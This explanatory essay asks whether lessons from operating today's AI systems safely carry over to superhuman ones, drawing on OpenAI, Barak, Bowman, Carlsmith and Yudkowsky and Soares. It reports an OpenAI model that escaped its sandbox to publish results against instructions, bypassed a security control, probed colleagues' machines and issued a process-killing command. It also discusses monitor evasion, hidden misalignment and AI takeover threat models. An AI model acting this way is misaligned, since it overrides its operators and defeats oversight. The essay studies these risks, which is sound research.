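# Whether the lessons of operating today's AI systems safely transfer to superhuman systems

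## What operational safety work is, and what it would mean for its lessons to transfer

Operational safety work means running safeguards around AI systems in use. It includes monitoring what a system does, responding to incidents, releasing new systems to a few users before many, limiting what a system can reach, and pausing it or rolling it back to an earlier version when something goes wrong. AI developers have learned a great deal from this work, nearly all of it on systems that their staff can still follow and switch off. Many people in the field expect future systems to outperform the staff, and they disagree about whether the lessons will still be useful then.

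The value of operational safety work depends on whether its lessons transfer to superhuman systems. Someone who thinks they won't may still value monitoring because it prevents ordinary damage, but will expect it to do little to prevent the worst outcomes. People who expect the lessons to transfer can treat each incident today as practice for a harder one.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year before. They describe the common strategy as defence in depth, in which developers put safeguards in training, in the product and after release, so that one layer may stop what another lets through. They also warn of important gaps in the evidence on how well these measures work in real use, partly because models change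 faster than anyone can test the safeguards under realistic conditions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) follows the same pattern, with isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model internally, and further protections after public release.

### The operational loop in one case

When something goes wrong, operators follow a loop in which they detect the problem, contain it, diagnose it, repair the model or its safeguards, verify the repair and restore access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is one unusually candid account of a whole loop. It concerns an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Two months before publishing this account, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry.

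OpenAI's evaluations, the tests it runs on a model before deployment, had not detected the behaviour, which appeared once staff began limited, monitored work with the model. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they ran, but this one often kept trying. In one exercise, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal channel. The contest's own instructions asked for a public submission, and the model followed those instead, spending about an hour finding a way past the sandbox before publishing its results. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, and when a security control blocked the attempt, it worked around the control. It stated its purpose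 openly, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working through a problem.

OpenAI contained the problem by pausing internal access to the model, but the pause came too late for the contest entry. The company quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. The entry revealed a better training recipe, which does no harm, but a pause could not have undone the release of a more dangerous secret either. OpenAI can now intervene faster. Its *Control Room* (2026) describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Those 35 seconds don't include the time that people or monitors need to notice and judge the problem.

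OpenAI's diagnosis had two parts. Its controls examined actions one by one, blocking some and asking the user to approve others, so a long series of acceptable steps could add up to something nobody would have approved. Its models also remembered instructions less well over long sessions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, finds it hard to believe in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026) that the model had simply forgotten it was supposed to stay in its sandbox. He thinks its goal overrode its instructions and the user's plain intent. OpenAI offers memory only as one example of what it fixed, so the two explanations may not differ much. But they lead to different expectations for the next model, because better memory would fix forgetting without stopping a goal from overriding instructions.

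To fix the observed failures, OpenAI turned them into new evaluations, and it reports that improvement on these led to safer behaviour in actual use. It also trained the model to retain instructions, gave users a better view of long sessions, and added trajectory-level monitoring, which reviews the model's whole sequence of actions rather than each action alone. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

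To test the fix, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity. In one miss, the model started a second coding session with a permissive setting it did not need. In another, it looked through other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In a third, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine. Mowshowitz notes that the damage was limited because the command timed out, so the low severity may have been partly luck.

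The replay is useful but limited evidence. The set was small, OpenAI published no catch rate, and the company graded its own misses. The model's behaviour also varies between runs, so a replayed situation may not produce the original misbehaviour. More important for what follows, a replay covers only failures that have already happened. A planted-fault test goes somewhat further because operators choose and insert known failures instead of waiting for incidents, then measure how many the safeguards catch and how fast.

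OpenAI then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards, and it was tuning them to interrupt users less often. The company argues that this experience supports iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps of growing capability and access and using what it learns at each step to make the next one safer. It says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Mowshowitz praises the pause and the candour, and he accepts that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem. If they only patch each symptom as it appears, he thinks the underlying problem will eventually cause serious harm. He considers this episode closer to patching, because the new safeguards mostly catch attempts and do not remove whatever leads the model to make them.

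### Four kinds of lesson

An operational lesson is anything operators learn from this work and could use again. Separating these lessons into four kinds is useful because a more capable system may not affect them all equally.

Tools, such as the trajectory monitor and Control Room, are the most tangible. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a larger set arranged in layers, with human responders at the end. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains that probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read a full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

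A procedure can stay in use after the tools that carry it out have been replaced. Examples include writing an evaluation after each incident and the replay test, which OpenAI used again on the July 2026 attack in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes another procedure, which would require developers to set out structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those required in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This suggests that lessons learned at one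 level may not fully transfer to the next.

Institutional capacities are the people, authority and habits that let an organisation act. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents sends serious alerts to members of a safety oversight team and a security incident team, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The monitoring would be of little use without people to respond. Willingness to accept setbacks is also an institutional capacity. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who was encouraged that the company had withdrawn a well-loved system even though this hurt its own research somewhat.

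Operational work also teaches developers how models fail. OpenAI learned from the long-horizon episode that a model persisting at a task may also persist in trying to get around restrictions, and that models follow instructions less reliably over long sessions. This knowledge can guide the design of future tools.

### Four outcomes of transfer

A lesson learned from one system transfers if it still reduces risk on a more capable one. Suppose OpenAI runs its trajectory monitor on a successor model. Transfer is full if the monitor catches the successor's violations as reliably as it caught the old model's. It is partial if the monitor catches familiar violations but misses new ones. It is absent if the successor's conduct is so far beyond what the monitor can assess that its alerts are unrelated to danger. Transfer can also be negative, when a lack of alerts gives operators false confidence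 and they widen access they would otherwise have kept narrow.

The long-horizon episode is an example of partial transfer. OpenAI had built its evaluations and its action-by-action controls around models that gave up when they hit a barrier. One of those controls still blocked the new model's first attempt to reach the private solutions, but the controls were no longer enough.

Negative transfer is harder to observe, but Mowshowitz describes one way it could happen. If developers keep correcting a model for the misbehaviour they catch, they risk teaching it to hide its misalignment. He suggests that when failures are frequent, developers might need to abandon the training run and rethink their approach, though he admits that this looks like an unreasonably high bar at present. OpenAI devotes part of its account of monitoring to this danger, discussing how to watch agents without rewarding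 evasion. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, raises a similar difficulty. A model that recognises a test may behave well in it and differently elsewhere, and its good score would then give operators no information about how it behaves outside the test.

Full transfer and negative transfer can look the same to operators for a long time, because the monitor raises few alerts in either case. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents covered tens of millions of work sessions over five months. No real session triggered the highest level of alert, and about 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate one, many of them deliberate tests by staff. Under the LessWrong post *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter asked how OpenAI had checked the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The reply was that a model would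 first have to think of such an attack, and that current models are so easy to monitor that the system should catch them planning it. That answer is reasonable for current models and was meant to cover only the near term, but it makes the lesson depend on models being easy to monitor, which may not be true of later ones.

### A more capable model and a system that could win

Much of the disagreement about transfer comes from people having different levels of AI capability in mind. Here, a superhuman system means an AI system or group of systems that outperforms the people and tools overseeing it at most tasks that matter for oversight. A model that is better at mathematics than every mathematician is not superhuman in this sense if ordinary staff with good tools can reliably tell what it is doing.

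A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which an AI, or a set of AIs, would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes. Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) distinguishes several forms of it. A single agent might be able to take over alone. A set of agents might do so by coordinating, or many agents might each seek power without coordinating, over a short or long period, with the same result for humans. A superhuman system need not have any such advantage if the rest of the world, with its own AI systems and defences, stays strong enough to stop it. A set of agents could have the advantage even if no single member does.

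Carlsmith calls the first deployment with such an advantage a first critical try, where a critical try is one in which failure would prevent any later attempt. Until that deployment, safety depends at least partly on what the AI is unable to do, and from then on it depends on what the AI chooses to do.

Claiming that a lesson transfers to a somewhat more capable model is therefore quite different from claiming that it transfers to a system that could win a conflict with humanity. If the lesson fails on the somewhat more capable model, the operators find out, pause the model and start the loop again, as OpenAI did. The loop starts with a failure and requires somebody who can respond to it, but after a failed critical try nobody can. A record of ten successful generations would be good evidence about the eleventh, but its value as evidence about a critical try depends on how closely the earlier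 conditions resembled the later ones.

Tools and knowledge from earlier rounds might still make failure on a critical try less likely, even though the loop could not run after such a failure. Carlsmith observes that people sometimes get complicated technical things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by first working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough. He thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that people won't learn enough from any such setting, perhaps because the systems will be working against attempts to learn their motives. One can accept this claim without accepting that there will be a critical try, and vice versa.

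Operational work might also delay or prevent a critical try. Agents may be unable to coordinate if every channel between them is monitored, and power-seeking spread over months gives humans time to notice and correct each instance. Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but could be difficult to maintain against highly superintelligent agents.

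People who expect superhuman AI take three main positions on whether these lessons transfer. Some hold that lessons carry over from each generation of models to the next, so developers who move in small enough steps and fix the problems each step exposes can reach superhuman systems with safeguards that work. Others hold that a superhuman system would defeat any operating regime its overseers could devise, so success with weaker systems is little evidence that a superhuman one could be operated safely. A third group expects a handoff, after which AI systems rather than people do most of the safety work on their successors. In this view, today's lessons matter mainly for reaching the handoff with AI systems that people have good reason to trust.

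## The case that lessons carry over from each generation of models to the next

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the best-known version of this position. OpenAI now sees the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at cognitive work in general, as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump from AI that solves toy problems to AI that changes the world. In that case, developers could only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for.

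OpenAI qualifies the claim by calling insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also expects that some models may be too risky to release in the usual way. It might test those models only in secure settings, limit access to trusted users, or release tools the models developed but not the models themselves.

OpenAI cites GPT-2 as an example of its older view that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. It announced the language model in February 2019 but at first withheld it for fear of malicious use. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and worked on the release, disputes this history. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that, according to Brundage, none of the caution came from expecting such a jump. He considers GPT-2 an early case of iterative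 deployment, because OpenAI released it in increments and shared lessons at each step. A follow-up OpenAI published six months after the announcement supports his account. By then the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, other developers had adopted similar staged releases, and outside researchers had studied how convincing people found the model's text.

The dispute matters because the two accounts of GPT-2 lead to opposite operational lessons. If OpenAI was cautious because of a mistaken theory, developers should release faster next time, but if the caution was part of the method, they should repeat it. Brundage fears that OpenAI's account sets a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, grants that the worries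 about GPT-2 look silly now. But nobody knew the model's effects in advance, and he thinks the point of iterative deployment is to find out while the developer can still turn the model off. His reading seems better, since a harmless outcome doesn't show that the precaution was unreasonable when OpenAI took it.

### Barak's sequence of models

OpenAI says little about why lessons should carry over. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, gives a fuller argument in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), written in a personal capacity. He expects AI to reach roughly AGI level within two to four years and assumes that even superhuman systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current models. That assumption makes lessons from current models relevant, and it leads him to doubt any safety technique that shows no sign of working on those models.

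Barak expects no distinct AGI moment. He thinks AI's abilities will stay uneven and that people may recognise AGI only in retrospect, as they do recessions. Developers would therefore have no period in which an expert AI researcher could solve safety before powerful agents spread through the economy. They need to build safety infrastructure now, because it takes years to put in place. Barak points out that many computer systems still used the cryptographic function MD5 in 2020, although researchers had known of its weaknesses since 1996.

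He also ranks detection above prevention, which makes monitoring central. Someone seeking a model's help with a weapon needs to get past its refusals only once but must avoid detection on every query. Developers can also set a low threshold for investigating, because investigating a flag takes effort but doesn't make the product worse. That lets them find new risks in real use before those risks cause large-scale damage.

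In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) and the discussion beneath it, Barak explained how he thinks lessons transfer. The book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction. A commenter asked whether Barak was claiming that work on problems such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules would show how to solve the separate problem of an attempted takeover. Barak replied that he imagines a sequence of models M1, M2, … of growing capability and a sequence of problems A1, A2, …, rather than one separate final problem. The task is always to generalise from A1, …, An to An+1.

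Barak uses cybersecurity as an example. AI might first match a top human expert of 2025, then a top hacking team, then the most capable state, and defenders would be using AI throughout. He responds similarly to Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare testing AI to making a colleague mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Barak says there would be many such colleagues, who would start as interns, go on to manage teams, and perhaps run a real town and then a province, with real consequences at each stage. He finds it very unlikely that they would all hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

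Barak says that he too expects current methods not to scale, and that researchers need to develop new ones. He doesn't expect success by default, but he claims that failures would grow in size and people would see them, so if humanity fails, it will have "had many shots and missed them all".

### Four premises

If developers are to learn their way to safe superhuman systems in this manner, four things have to be true. Barak doesn't list them in this form, but his argument depends on each:

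1. Steps are small, so that each model resembles the last in the ways that matter for safety.
2. Bad tendencies appear at survivable scale, before any model can do irreparable harm.
3. Developers repair the failures they observe at the root.
4. Each repair holds for at least one more step.

**Small steps.** If the steps between models are large, a good record on M1 to Mn is weak evidence about Mn+1. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, and that he wasn't convinced OpenAI's systems would differ so little. Mowshowitz thinks there have already been several plausible jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that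 "continuous" in AI forecasting means only that progress follows its past trend, so continuous progress can still be very fast. OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s.

Whether a step is small therefore depends on how much capability grows while developers diagnose and repair the last failure. Barak, citing the research organisation METR, assumes that the length of task AI can complete quadruples every year. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), has since estimated that it doubles roughly every four months, or grows eightfold each year. If a repair takes three months, task length grows by about 40 per cent in that time at Barak's rate and by nearly 70 per cent at Anthropic's. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, but the faster trend leaves less time for repairs.

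One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, agreed with Barak that progress would be continuous but thought it would be too fast for the most useful failures to happen in time. For example, he didn't expect an AI to take over its developer's data centre and get caught before another AI took over for good. Barak answered that several companies would release models in quick succession, so successive models would differ less than those in the scenario. He agreed that a world with no competition and only internal deployment would be risky. The size of each step therefore depends partly on policy, because when a developer keeps several generations private, outsiders experience them as one large step.

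The steps between generations could also be large because the technology changes. Barak accepts that lessons might not carry over if superintelligence needs completely different methods, but he thinks superintelligence would then be further away. A commenter objected that both scaling and new methods might lead to superintelligence, and that a new method could arrive at any time. Barak called this an anti-empirical stance, because no evidence from current systems could count against it. The objection still seems sound, since a breakthrough can bring superintelligence closer. It is also partly testable, because researchers can study which earlier safety methods still worked after the shift to reasoning models, which OpenAI's 2025 statement describes as a new paradigm.

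Barak expects models' tendency to act covertly for their own ends to change gradually between generations, so that researchers can observe it well before superintelligence. He notes that he and his colleagues have already observed some of it in current models. If bad tendencies instead stayed hidden until a model was strong enough to take over, developers could learn everything possible from the failures they see and still be unprepared for a takeover attempt. Barak thinks this would require an unlikely combination. A model would have to develop the covert tendency and care only about takeover, since a model with other aims would have reason to pursue them sooner. It would also have to identify with later models closely enough to leave the takeover to one of them.

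A commenter described how an AI might give no warning before it tries to take over. Suppose its estimate of its chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act only when the estimate reaches 23 per cent. For 22 days it looks harmless. Barak replied that this assumes the AI is a single entity that cares only about takeover. He thinks that with many copies running at several companies, people might detect some of them even if every copy calculated correctly.

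Having many copies does make detection more likely if the copies take risks independently. If each of 5,000 copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving itself away, the chance that at least one will is over 99 per cent. But copies of one model are likely to behave alike, and a copy that is only waiting may do nothing that anyone could detect. For that case, Barak has to rely on his other argument, that models are unlikely to wait across generations.

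Barak accepts that people might "explain away" the failures they see. Successive models would then still provide plenty of warnings, but the underlying tendency would remain until it caused a failure too large to survive. One commenter wanted developers to prove they had fixed such tendencies before building anything more capable. The proof would be almost no failures in safety tests, no deleted codebases and no lies in the model's reasoning on tasks within its abilities. The commenter saw no reason to trust a plan for hard cases that was not yet working in easy ones. The many small failures of current models support Barak's view that problems appear early, but they are also evidence that developers have not been fixing them thoroughly.

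If a repair has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each step to a more capable model, its chance of surviving twenty steps is only about 36 per cent. A gradualist can accept this, because developers test again after each step and replace whatever has stopped working. But if repairs don't last even one step, every new model starts with safeguards that worked only on the previous one.

Mowshowitz expects that to happen at what he calls phase changes, when a rise in capability both defeats existing safety methods and makes their failure more dangerous. MIRI points out that OpenAI said in 2023 that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence because they relied on human supervision. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI says it is looking for methods that improve as models become more capable. It believes these could align superintelligence but concedes that nobody has proved it. Mowshowitz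 shares the aim and supports iterative deployment for now, provided developers also use it to work out when to stop.

Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI assumes AI will remain a "mere tool" under human direction. He expects competition to push companies to remove people from any process they slow down. OpenAI can reply that it has made human control a design principle and is developing ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Mowshowitz approves of that work but doubts that it can withstand the commercial pressure. If he is right, developers could lose the ability to notice and correct failures even if the steps between models stayed small.

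### Catching misalignment without first solving it

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, proposes a procedure based on the gradualist case. Bowman doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt to align a model will succeed. He recommends building many largely independent ways to catch a misaligned model, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. He intends this for early AGI, which would match human experts in at least some important fields.

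A developer following the plan would take a pretrained model, train it to be helpful and honest, and audit it at several points, including by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If the developer found a warning sign, such as the model pretending to be aligned, it would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. It would repeat this until the warning signs stopped, or until it had failed often enough to conclude that it needed a different plan. The developer would also monitor the model after release and return to diagnosis if it found a problem.

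Bowman hypothesizes that this process will probably end after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that a model which gets through is very likely to be aligned. As early evidence, he cites Anthropic's tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, which found reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Changes to training partly fixed it. He also knew of essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. A year later, such testing did miss problems with OpenAI's long-horizon model. Monitoring during use caught them, roughly as Bowman's later bumpers should, but too late to stop the contest entry.

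Several bumpers give less protection if they tend to fail together. Suppose each of six bumpers misses a misaligned model 30 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, all six fail in about 0.07 per cent of cases, but if they always coincide, all six fail in 30 per cent. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's layered safeguards have this problem, because the skills a model needs to evade one layer would mostly get it past the others. He thinks several layers may amount to one extra chance at most. In this example, one extra independent chance would give a miss rate of 9 per cent.

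Bowman agrees that no single method is reliable enough, but he thinks half a dozen good ones would be very hard for a model of roughly human ability to evade. The model would have to keep its intention out of both its written reasoning and its readable internal states, and tell real opportunities from artificial tests, while people regularly checked its work. He proposes testing the methods together by having researchers who know all of them build a misaligned model designed to evade them. If the researchers succeed, the methods need improvement, but he would count their failure as only indirect evidence of safety, because many other misaligned models are possible.

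Like Mowshowitz, Bowman worries that repeatedly correcting the problems that tests catch will favour models that hide their misalignment. He thinks excellent and varied bumpers might withstand thousands of rounds of retraining, while a set of only two or three might fail after a handful of rounds.

He says the danger depends on how common misalignment is, and a calculation shows why. Suppose the audits pass every aligned model and one in a hundred misaligned models. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred does, the chance is about 50 per cent. A long run of failed audits suggests that developers are closer to the second case, so they should put less trust in the first model that passes.

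Bowman doesn't extend the plan to systems far beyond human ability. He expects both halves of his hypothesis to weaken there, because existing methods may no longer produce an aligned model and a misaligned one may get past the bumpers in ways no human tester would think of. He hopes early AGI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. His essay therefore supports carrying lessons over to roughly human-level systems, but only indirectly to systems beyond them.

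### Limits on what a capable system can do

Some gradualists put less weight on aligning each model and more on the world around it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They deny that greater capability would by itself take control away from people. Even with AI far more advanced than today's, they expect people and organisations to stay in charge and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

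Narayanan and Kapoor expect large effects from AI to take decades, because building dependable products and getting people to use them takes much longer than inventing a method. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of driving. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's validation, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in the historical data but didn't help predict new cases.

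These examples support learning from use, since the sepsis tool's real performance became clear only in hospitals, but none of the systems involved resisted correction. The argument that change will be slow is stronger for hospitals and roads than for an AI developer's laboratory, where staff can start using a new model immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks come mainly from deployment, but OpenAI's long-horizon model got around its restrictions during limited internal use.

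"AI as Normal Technology" relies mainly on resilience to handle catastrophic risks, meaning society's ability to limit damage and recover when something fails. It treats superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent, and makes no predictions about what lies beyond the world it describes. The essay gives reasons to expect small steps and time for repairs, but it doesn't claim that the lessons would still work on a superhuman system if one arrived.

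In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea with its present weapons might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak thinks the same could hold for AI if aligned systems have far more computing power than misaligned ones, much as police and armies now have more resources than criminals. Developers could then keep learning from failures even when the systems that fail are superhuman.

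This defence requires most of the superhuman systems to be aligned, and their developers would have aligned them using the same lessons that may not transfer. A flaw that their methods missed in one model could be present in many others. Barak accepts that once AI is deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure, models that all turned malicious at once could cause damage up to and including extinction. He hopes that by then researchers will have strong ways to measure, monitor and predict the risks.

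## The case that a superhuman system would defeat any operating regime

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its accompanying online resources from MIRI that nobody could be sure the methods Barak hopes for worked until everyone's survival already depended on them. One commenter on Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* thought the best statement of this argument was probably one of those resources, "A Closer Look at Before and After", and another pasted in its text.

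### From Before to After

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into two periods, Before and After. In Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone and can't resist attempts to change its goals. In After, one or more superintelligences could kill everyone if they preferred to. The argument doesn't depend on the change being sudden. As one defender of the argument wrote in reply to Barak, developers still have to carry their methods from Before into After, even if AI moves between them gradually.

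The next premise is that all of developers' evidence about their safeguards must come from Before. Developers learn how good a safeguard is partly by seeing it fail, and in the period After, a serious enough failure kills the people running the test. This applies to monitoring as well as training. A developer might improve its monitor each time it caught a model scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply. But the decisive test of the improved monitor would come only when a model could really take over, and if the monitor failed then, nobody could improve it again. A commenter under Barak's non-review suggested that such a monitor might all along have missed a short thought in which the model dropped the subject of takeover because it couldn't yet win.

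Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that an AI's behaviour changes once it is able to take over. Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. The townspeople are watching him, and they can still beat him up and refuse him the real job. Bob gains little by misbehaving, so you learn little from his good conduct about what he would do once he could order the army to intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election. An AI that developers can safely test is in Bob's position as mock dictator, because it doesn't see a realistic chance of taking over.

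Barak replies that many Bobs working in real jobs would be unlikely to all hide their intentions. This is a good answer if Bob has been plotting from the start. It is weaker if he is sincere, because he can believe himself trustworthy until he has an army, and before then he has nothing to hide. Barak could still respond that a mayor faces real temptations, so some Bobs should misbehave while the damage is small.

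Researchers might try to get round the problem by making a weak AI believe it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could work with a good enough theory of how the AI thinks. Researchers could then predict the AI's state of mind when it really could take over, and build simulations that produced a similar state. But they would be relying on a theory that nobody had tested on an AI with that option. An AI's mind may change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, and any successors it builds may work differently from the AI the researchers studied.

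Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that success would require the kind of understanding that lets engineers occasionally get a space probe right the first time. They think AI research has nothing like it and that developers should therefore stop trying to build more powerful systems.

This reasoning makes a strong case that nobody can fully test an operating regime for superhuman AI in advance. It doesn't by itself show that every such regime would fail, because an untested regime could still work. For the stronger conclusion, Yudkowsky relies on further claims, several of which he lists in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) (ASI means artificial superintelligence). They include the claims that training doesn't give an AI the goals its developers intended and that people can't foresee everything a planner much smarter than themselves might do. Someone who doubts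 those claims can accept the before-and-after argument and still think an operating regime has a reasonable chance of working.

A commenter under Barak's non-review described a different danger, which would remain even if alignment methods transferred perfectly. Suppose the methods bring a weak model's goals within a small distance of humanity's, and later bring a powerful model's goals within the same distance. The weak model would do broadly helpful work, but the powerful one might get rid of people to satisfy the small part of its goals that doesn't match theirs. A safeguard could therefore work as well as before and no longer be good enough.

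### Whether people can avoid a critical try

The before-and-after argument assumes that AI will at some point be able to win. Carlsmith's 2024 analysis examines that assumption by asking whether people can keep AI from getting each of four kinds of decisive strategic advantage. He also cautions that a critical try need not be frightening if failure is unlikely. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water makes a critical try with respect to deadly poison, and would learn nothing useful from failure, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. Carlsmith leaves open how likely failure is for AI.

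| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | Carlsmith's view of the prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AI agents | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | A set of AI agents that are able to act together | Harder, because people will probably need some AI agents to restrain others |
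| Short-term correlation | A set of AI agents that all seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because stopping the agents from communicating is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | A set of AI agents that all seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each case |

Carlsmith wants people to make sure that no single AI is ever able to take over. But the obvious ways of doing this use more AI. Defending against a superhuman hacker may take a superhuman defender, and supervising an assistant whose behaviour no human understands may take another AI that understands it. If only other powerful agents are holding back one powerful agent, they may all be able to take over together.

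This matters for operational safety because developers already use models to monitor other models. Monitoring adds protection while people can check the monitors. Once they can't, the monitors are among the systems that could win together, and safety depends on the monitors not joining the systems they watch. Carlsmith mentions some ways to rely less on AI agents, including AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, technology whose properties people can verify, and defences that are inherently stronger than the attacks against them. He still thinks that if development continues unabated, some set of agents will probably be able to win by coordinating.

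In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky argues that rival superintelligences wouldn't protect anyone, because they would be clever enough to negotiate a settlement that suited them all and didn't spare the Earth or its sunlight. His argument assumes that nobody knows how to align any of them. If some of the most powerful systems did care about people, they would have a reason to bargain on people's behalf, so the argument doesn't rule out Barak's hope that aligned systems will hold most of the power.

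In the correlated cases, the agents don't need to communicate. A war or a natural disaster could make power grabs more attractive to many of them at once, or one agent's visible attempt could prompt others to join in. Fast incident response is most clearly valuable in these cases. If two agents escape from their developers six months apart, people may have contained the first before the second gets going, but if they escape days apart, people may face both at once. Better detection and containment would shorten the gap people need between escapes to handle them one at a time.

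Carlsmith adds that people may not know when the first critical try is happening, and that surviving it may only lead to another with a more powerful system. A commenter on Barak's non-review compared this to a repeated game that humanity can lose only once. If each round carried a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the cumulative risk would pass 50 per cent in the seventh round.

### A different regime that may be similar enough

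Carlsmith therefore grants much of what Yudkowsky and Soares assume about AI's power, but he treats whether people can learn enough in safer settings as a separate question. A commenter on Barak's non-review defended that kind of learning. The commenter agreed that conditions in which mistakes kill you differ from conditions in which they don't, but said the two might be similar in the relevant respects, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. In the commenter's view, an argument as abstract as the one about Before and After can't establish that this particular change of conditions is risky.

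Another commenter answered that the relevant difference is the incentive to defect. An AI has little reason to turn on its developers during a test if it can't confidently take over, but may have a strong reason once it can. An AI with only a 10 per cent chance of succeeding might still try, because it expected stronger AIs to displace it later. People would then get a warning, but they would still have no experience with an AI that had a 95 per cent chance. The commenter admitted to having little beyond intuition to support this and suspected that the two sides simply had different intuitions.

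The Australian example shows that a difference matters only if it affects what you care about. But engineers can trust the machine abroad because they know which differences to check. Australian mains voltage is about twice the American voltage, for example, so a machine designed only for the American supply could burn out. Nobody has a comparable list of the conditions that affect whether an AI model stays loyal. Having the option to take over is an obvious candidate, and it is the condition testers find hardest to reproduce.

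Barak objects that "taking over" is not one event. He asks whether taking over the United States would count, or North Korea, or a company that then slowly grew in power. He expects AI to gain different dangerous abilities at different times, so there should be many intermediate cases, including AIs that already control something worth abusing.

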